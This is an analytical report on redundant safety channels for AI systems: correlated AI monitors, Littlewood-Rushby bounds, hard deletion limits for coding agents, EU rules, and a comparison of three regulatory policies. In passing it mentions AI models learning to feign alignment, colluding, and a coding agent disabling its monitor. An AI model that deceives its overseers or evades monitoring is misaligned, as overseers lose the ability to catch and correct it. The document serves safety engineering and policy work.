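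AI monitors tend to make the same mistakes, so a second one may add little. There are also no agreed failure rates for these monitors, so a regulator who demanded a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would have no handbook to check a developer's figure against, and the figure could go out of date with the next version of the model.

These objections apply most strongly to a rule requiring a second AI monitor on every system. They are weaker against a rule requiring a different kind of second channel, or one requiring only that someone find out when the warning signal has stopped working.

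### How extra safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises Sagan's three reasons:

- The new safeguard may fail together with the old one. A larger guard force is also more likely to include someone who is working with the attackers.
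- People may shirk when they know that others are checking too. Norman suspects this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down, after more than 100 people had reviewed it.
- People may take more risks because they feel protected. If a machine has a second limit detector, operators may be willing to run it past the first.

A fourth reason, from Norman, is that dedicated workers bypass any safeguard that stops them from doing their work, for example by propping open a locked door.

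Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the outcome depends on how much the guards shirk, and that no public data existed on this. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried milder versions, in which each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. If each of n guards has effectiveness e, and their lapses are otherwise independent, the group's effectiveness is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

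| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps in all three versions, which differ only in the effect of the third and later guards. Adding a second guard would make the site less secure only if it cut each guard's effectiveness from 75% to below 50%. Sagan's warning about shirking is therefore a stronger reason not to add a third and fourth reviewer than not to add a second.

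Later work has not settled how much the problem matters. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) argued that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis*, the journal that published Sagan's, had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

In an AI system, the second and third reasons apply to the people around it, since automatic channels don't shirk. A nurse who knows that both a triage model and a backup rule have checked a patient may look less closely. The hospital could measure this by planting test cases with known errors and comparing how many a nurse catches when told that one automatic check has run and when told that two have. Bunn recommended a similar test for guard forces, using mock attacks to find out how a force's performance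 changes with its size.

Bunn also warned that a site under pressure to add guards quickly may overwork the ones it has or cut background checks and training. There was some evidence of this at American nuclear plants after 2001. A legal deadline for second channels could have a similar effect if developers met it by installing whichever monitor was quickest to set up.

### The limits of proving independence

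Regulators like redundancy partly because they can multiply the failure probabilities of independent parts to calculate reliability levels too high for any practical test to demonstrate. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of aviation regulation, argues that this calculation is much weaker proof of reliability than it looks.

The calculation requires a measure of how independent the parts are. Engineers could measure this directly by testing the parts together and counting joint failures. But joint failures are so rare that the test would take impossibly long, which is the problem the multiplication was supposed to avoid. Using different designs helps, but engineers first have to decide what counts as different. Two components with different wiring may still be designed around the same assumptions about normal weather, and then unusual weather will strain both.

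Regulators can't easily settle this by writing "independent" into a rule, because authorities can interpret the same wording differently. When Boeing was certifying the 747-400, the American and European authorities had identically worded requirements for segregating redundant wiring. The Europeans interpreted theirs more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process.

Downer also shows that an extra part can itself cause harm. Suppose a hypothetical aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine fails on 1 flight in 10, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft to an explosion or to the failure of every engine is about 2.8% per flight. With four engines, it rises to about 3.9% because the added risk of explosion outweighs the benefit of more backup engines. An AI monitor that can undo an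 agent's changes to a live database carries a similar risk because it is a second program that can damage the data, so a monitor that can only pause the agent is much safer.

Downer accepts that redundancy can improve reliability and does not conclude that engineers should give it up. Airliners are about as safe as regulators predict, which Downer attributes mainly to long service records and to new designs that closely resemble old ones, and less to the calculations. AI developers can't rely on the same kind of evidence, because their models change too much from year to year.

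Downer's argument is strongest for failure rates like one in a billion and has less force for easier targets. To show with 95% confidence that two monitors jointly miss fewer than 1 danger in 100, a tester needs about 300 realistic dangerous examples with no joint miss, compared with about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. An AI monitor that reliably met the 1 in 100 target would already be useful, and a developer can test for it.

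### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to avoid measuring how two channels' failures overlap when one channel is very simple. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might believe, without being certain, that it contains no design fault.

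Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The method uses a different kind of probability for each:

- pA is the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand.
- pB is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail.

The system fails only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, that can't happen. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that it fails every time A does. This gives:

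P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

Multiplying pA by pB is valid here because whether B has a fault does not depend on how hard a particular demand is. If pA and pB are known, learning that A has failed therefore gives no further information about whether B is perfect. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two fallible channels would not be valid. When one fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

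In practice the assessors have to estimate both numbers, and one mistake could make both estimates wrong. If someone misunderstood what counts as dangerous, for instance, both channels may carry out the wrong requirement faithfully. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that the system always fails if such a fault exists:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

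Here PA and PB are the assessors' estimates, assuming there is no common fault. In the example Littlewood and Rushby consider plausible, C is 0.00001, PA is 0.001 and PB is 0.01. The product of PA and PB is also 0.00001, so the system fails on at most about 2 demands in 100,000.

Improving each channel would soon stop helping. If PA and PB were both 0.0001, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about 1 in 100,000. Shared faults set a floor on the total, as the beta factor does for a pair of identical sensors.

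The bound also requires that either channel can make the system safe without the other, and that very little machinery connects them. The formula covers design faults, so the designer has to add random hardware failures separately. A single failure of B in its final testing disproves the claim that it is perfect, and the developer then has to replace the whole channel.

Later papers relax some of these assumptions. In Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, assessors state their confidence in each number, and the method adds up their doubts. If they are 95% sure that pA is below 0.0001 and 90% sure that pB is below 0.0001, their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability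 of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" second channel, which may fail, but only extremely rarely.

### Simple rules and hardware limits for AI

An AI model cannot serve as channel B, because nobody can show that a neural network works correctly on every input. A fixed rule or a physical limit can sometimes serve, if it is simple enough to check completely. Examples are a speed governor on a robot, a bumper switch that cuts power to the motor, and a database account without permission to delete.

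Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of a coding agent's dangerous commands. The company adds a program that blocks any command that would delete more than 100 records. It puts the chance that this program has a fault at 1%, and the chance of a mistake affecting both channels at 0.1%. For the commands that the limit covers, the bound is:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.002

Only about 1 dangerous deletion in 500 would get past both, compared with 1 in 18 for two such AI reviewers if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. But the limit does nothing about a command that leaks passwords. If it covers a share s of all dangerous commands, and the reviewer misses 10% of the rest, the overall miss rate is at most about:

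0.002s + 0.1(1 − s)

| Share of dangerous commands that the limit covers | Dangerous commands that both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.1% |
| 60% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 1.2% |

The limit catches more dangerous commands than a second AI reviewer does once it covers about 46% of them. Below that, the second reviewer catches more, even though it shares many of the first reviewer's mistakes. Nearly all the remaining misses are commands the limit doesn't cover, so adding another rule that covers some of them helps far more than perfecting the limit.

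The designer also has to choose the right thing to measure. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight on which a monitor for faulty data treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as impossible. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as intended, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. For the A340, Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, because that would reveal trouble earlier than a low fuel level would and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. The number of records a command would delete is a good measure for similar reasons, since a program can count them before the command runs.

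Some dangers have no such measure. For example, no short rule can determine whether a patient's story fits the diagnosis. For these dangers, the second channel has to be a person or another fallible model, and the bound does not apply.

### Seven alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

AI developers also build layers of protection into the model through training methods that make it behave well. Several developers describe this as defence in depth, meaning that one layer should hold when another fails. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether the layers would fail in the same circumstances.

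Dung and Mai judged seven techniques against seven conditions:

1. Safety costs so much in money or performance that developers won't pay for it. Dung and Mai call this cost the safety tax.
2. AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
3. Models learn early in training to pretend to share human goals.
4. AI systems collude with each other.
5. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
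6. Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
7. Good behaviour in training turns into something dangerous in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the answers, following written principles | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
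| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 (1 unclear) |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and change patterns inside the model that correspond to ideas such as honesty | 3, 7 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1 (2 and 4 unclear) |
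| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger one on the results | 1, 7 |

The first three methods are cheap and fit easily into how companies train models today, but they share five of the seven conditions. A company that used all three could say it had three layers, but all three might fail if, for example, its models learned to feign good behaviour. Debate and representation engineering share only the seventh condition, so they would make a better pair in theory, but nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

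Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The entries are judgements from the literature, and some are open to dispute. For instance, iterated amplification is listed in the summary as not prone to deception or collusion, but the discussion says it may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a failure condition also wouldn't necessarily fail on the same occasion. The study covers training methods and leaves out monitoring, though Dung and Mai call monitoring a promising extra layer because it works so differently.

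This is a reason for regulators not to simply require a certain number of layers, since a developer could comply with techniques that share most of their weaknesses. A requirement to show what each layer would still catch when the others fail is harder to meet superficially. The safety tax also gives some support to a legal requirement, because a company that pays for a costly safeguard alone may fall behind its competitors, and a rule that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage.

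### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14, on human oversight, requires the developer to design the system so that people can monitor it, notice malfunctions, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and states that robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions". The developer can therefore comply through redundancy or choose another method.

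Article 14 requires redundancy in one case, among the people who check a system's output. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

These articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety law. If a developer lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements.

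The amendment also defines a "safety component" more precisely, as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. A monitor that warns of danger fits the first part. Software that only makes a product more convenient does not count, unless its failure would put someone at risk.

The 2026 amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk requirements. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the new Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. It requires that a fault in a control system not lead to a hazardous situation, but leaves the method to the manufacturer. For autonomous mobile machines, it is more specific. If one needs a supervisory function, which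 sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor, it must not be able to operate while that function is inactive.

International standards describe methods but impose few obligations. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers functional safety and AI, including the use of a conventional safety function to protect people from equipment that an AI controls. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. The committee has worked on a follow-up specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to contain requirements.

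| Text | Duty | Option |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can notice malfunctions, override the system and stop it | How the system alerts them, and through how many channels |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience to errors and faults | Redundancy, backup plans or fail-safe plans |
| Machinery Regulation | Control faults create no hazard, and an autonomous machine stays still without its supervisory function where it needs one | Whether to use redundant channels |
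| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None | Conventional safety functions around an AI system |

None of these texts requires a second warning channel for AI systems in general. The rule on supervisory functions comes closest to protecting a warning signal, which it does by stopping the machine. The UN rules for automated vehicles likewise leave the manufacturer to justify its choice between separate and shared signals.

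### Three policies compared

A regulator who wanted to go further could choose among three policies. The first requires a second channel for every warning. The second requires one only where a missed warning could cause severe harm. The third allows a single channel but requires the system to stop if it loses that channel.

| System | Second channel for every warning | Second channel where harm could be severe | Stop when the warning is lost |
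|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | Duplicates minor alerts, such as an open lid | Separate distance sensor that cuts motor power | Safe on most pavements, dangerous on a road crossing |
| Hospital triage model | More alarms for busy nurses | Fixed limits on vital signs that can only raise a patient's priority | Safe only if enough nurses can take over |
| Coding agent with live access | Slows harmless work on test systems | Permissions and deletion limits outside the agent's control | Usually cheap, if it stops between changes |

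A stopped delivery robot is mostly a nuisance, unless it stops in traffic. Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots for ten hours a day, and each loses its warning channel and stops once every 500 hours. There would be 20 stops a day, and if the robots spend 5% of their time crossing roads, about one of those stops would happen in traffic. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second needs about 7 seconds to cross a 10-metre road, so it needs a backup good enough to get it to the kerb, but not to finish the delivery. In the EU, the robot would probably count as an autonomous machine, so the rule on supervisory functions could apply to it.

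Stopping is harder for the triage model, which ranks emergency patients by urgency. If its warnings fail for two hours in which 40 patients arrive, and a nurse needs 5 minutes to assess each one by hand, the hospital has to find 200 minutes of nursing time. Two nurses could cover that if they were free. But a network failure could block the warnings and also slow down everything else the nurses use, so the hospital has to practise the handover to manual assessment under those conditions as well as on quiet days.

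In emergency triage, a fixed rule makes a good second channel for some patients. For example, it could mark anyone with very low blood oxygen as urgent, whatever the model's ranking. Because the rule can only raise a patient's priority, its mistakes cannot directly move a sick person down the queue, though wrongly raising too many patients would make others wait. The rule cannot help patients with normal readings but alarming symptoms, for whom the nurse is still the second channel. The AI Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so Articles 14 and 15 will cover new AI triage systems from December 2027.

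The coding agent can usually wait. It should stop between changes, because a half-finished database update may be worse than either the old version or the new one. If the agent stops whenever the monitor is lost, it also gains nothing by disabling it, whether by accident or otherwise. Most coding agents fall outside the AI Act's high-risk categories, so this policy would be a new obligation for them.

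But a stop rule helps only when a monitor goes silent. Suppose the agent's AI reviewer is down 1% of the time and misses 10% of dangerous commands when it is running. Without a stop rule, about 10.9% of dangerous commands get through. With a perfect stop rule, 10% still do, because nearly all the misses happen while the reviewer is running. A deletion limit that covers 60% of the dangerous commands would reduce the figure to 4.1%. For a distance sensor that often dies but rarely misreads, the stop rule would prevent most of the failures.

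The first policy is the weakest. It requires spending money on trivial alerts, and a developer could find it cheaper to remove a minor warning than to duplicate it. The third is a sensible minimum wherever stopping is safe, because it costs little and doesn't require agreed failure rates. The second should be added for severe risks where stopping is dangerous or the monitor is more likely to be wrong than silent, preferably with a simple rule or hardware limit as the extra channel.

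Requiring a second channel only for sufficiently severe failures depends on an honest judgement of severity. Boeing classed unwanted MCAS activation as "major" and could therefore use a single sensor. A developer whose own classification decides whether it must pay for a second channel has the same incentive to choose the lower class, so someone else should check the classification.
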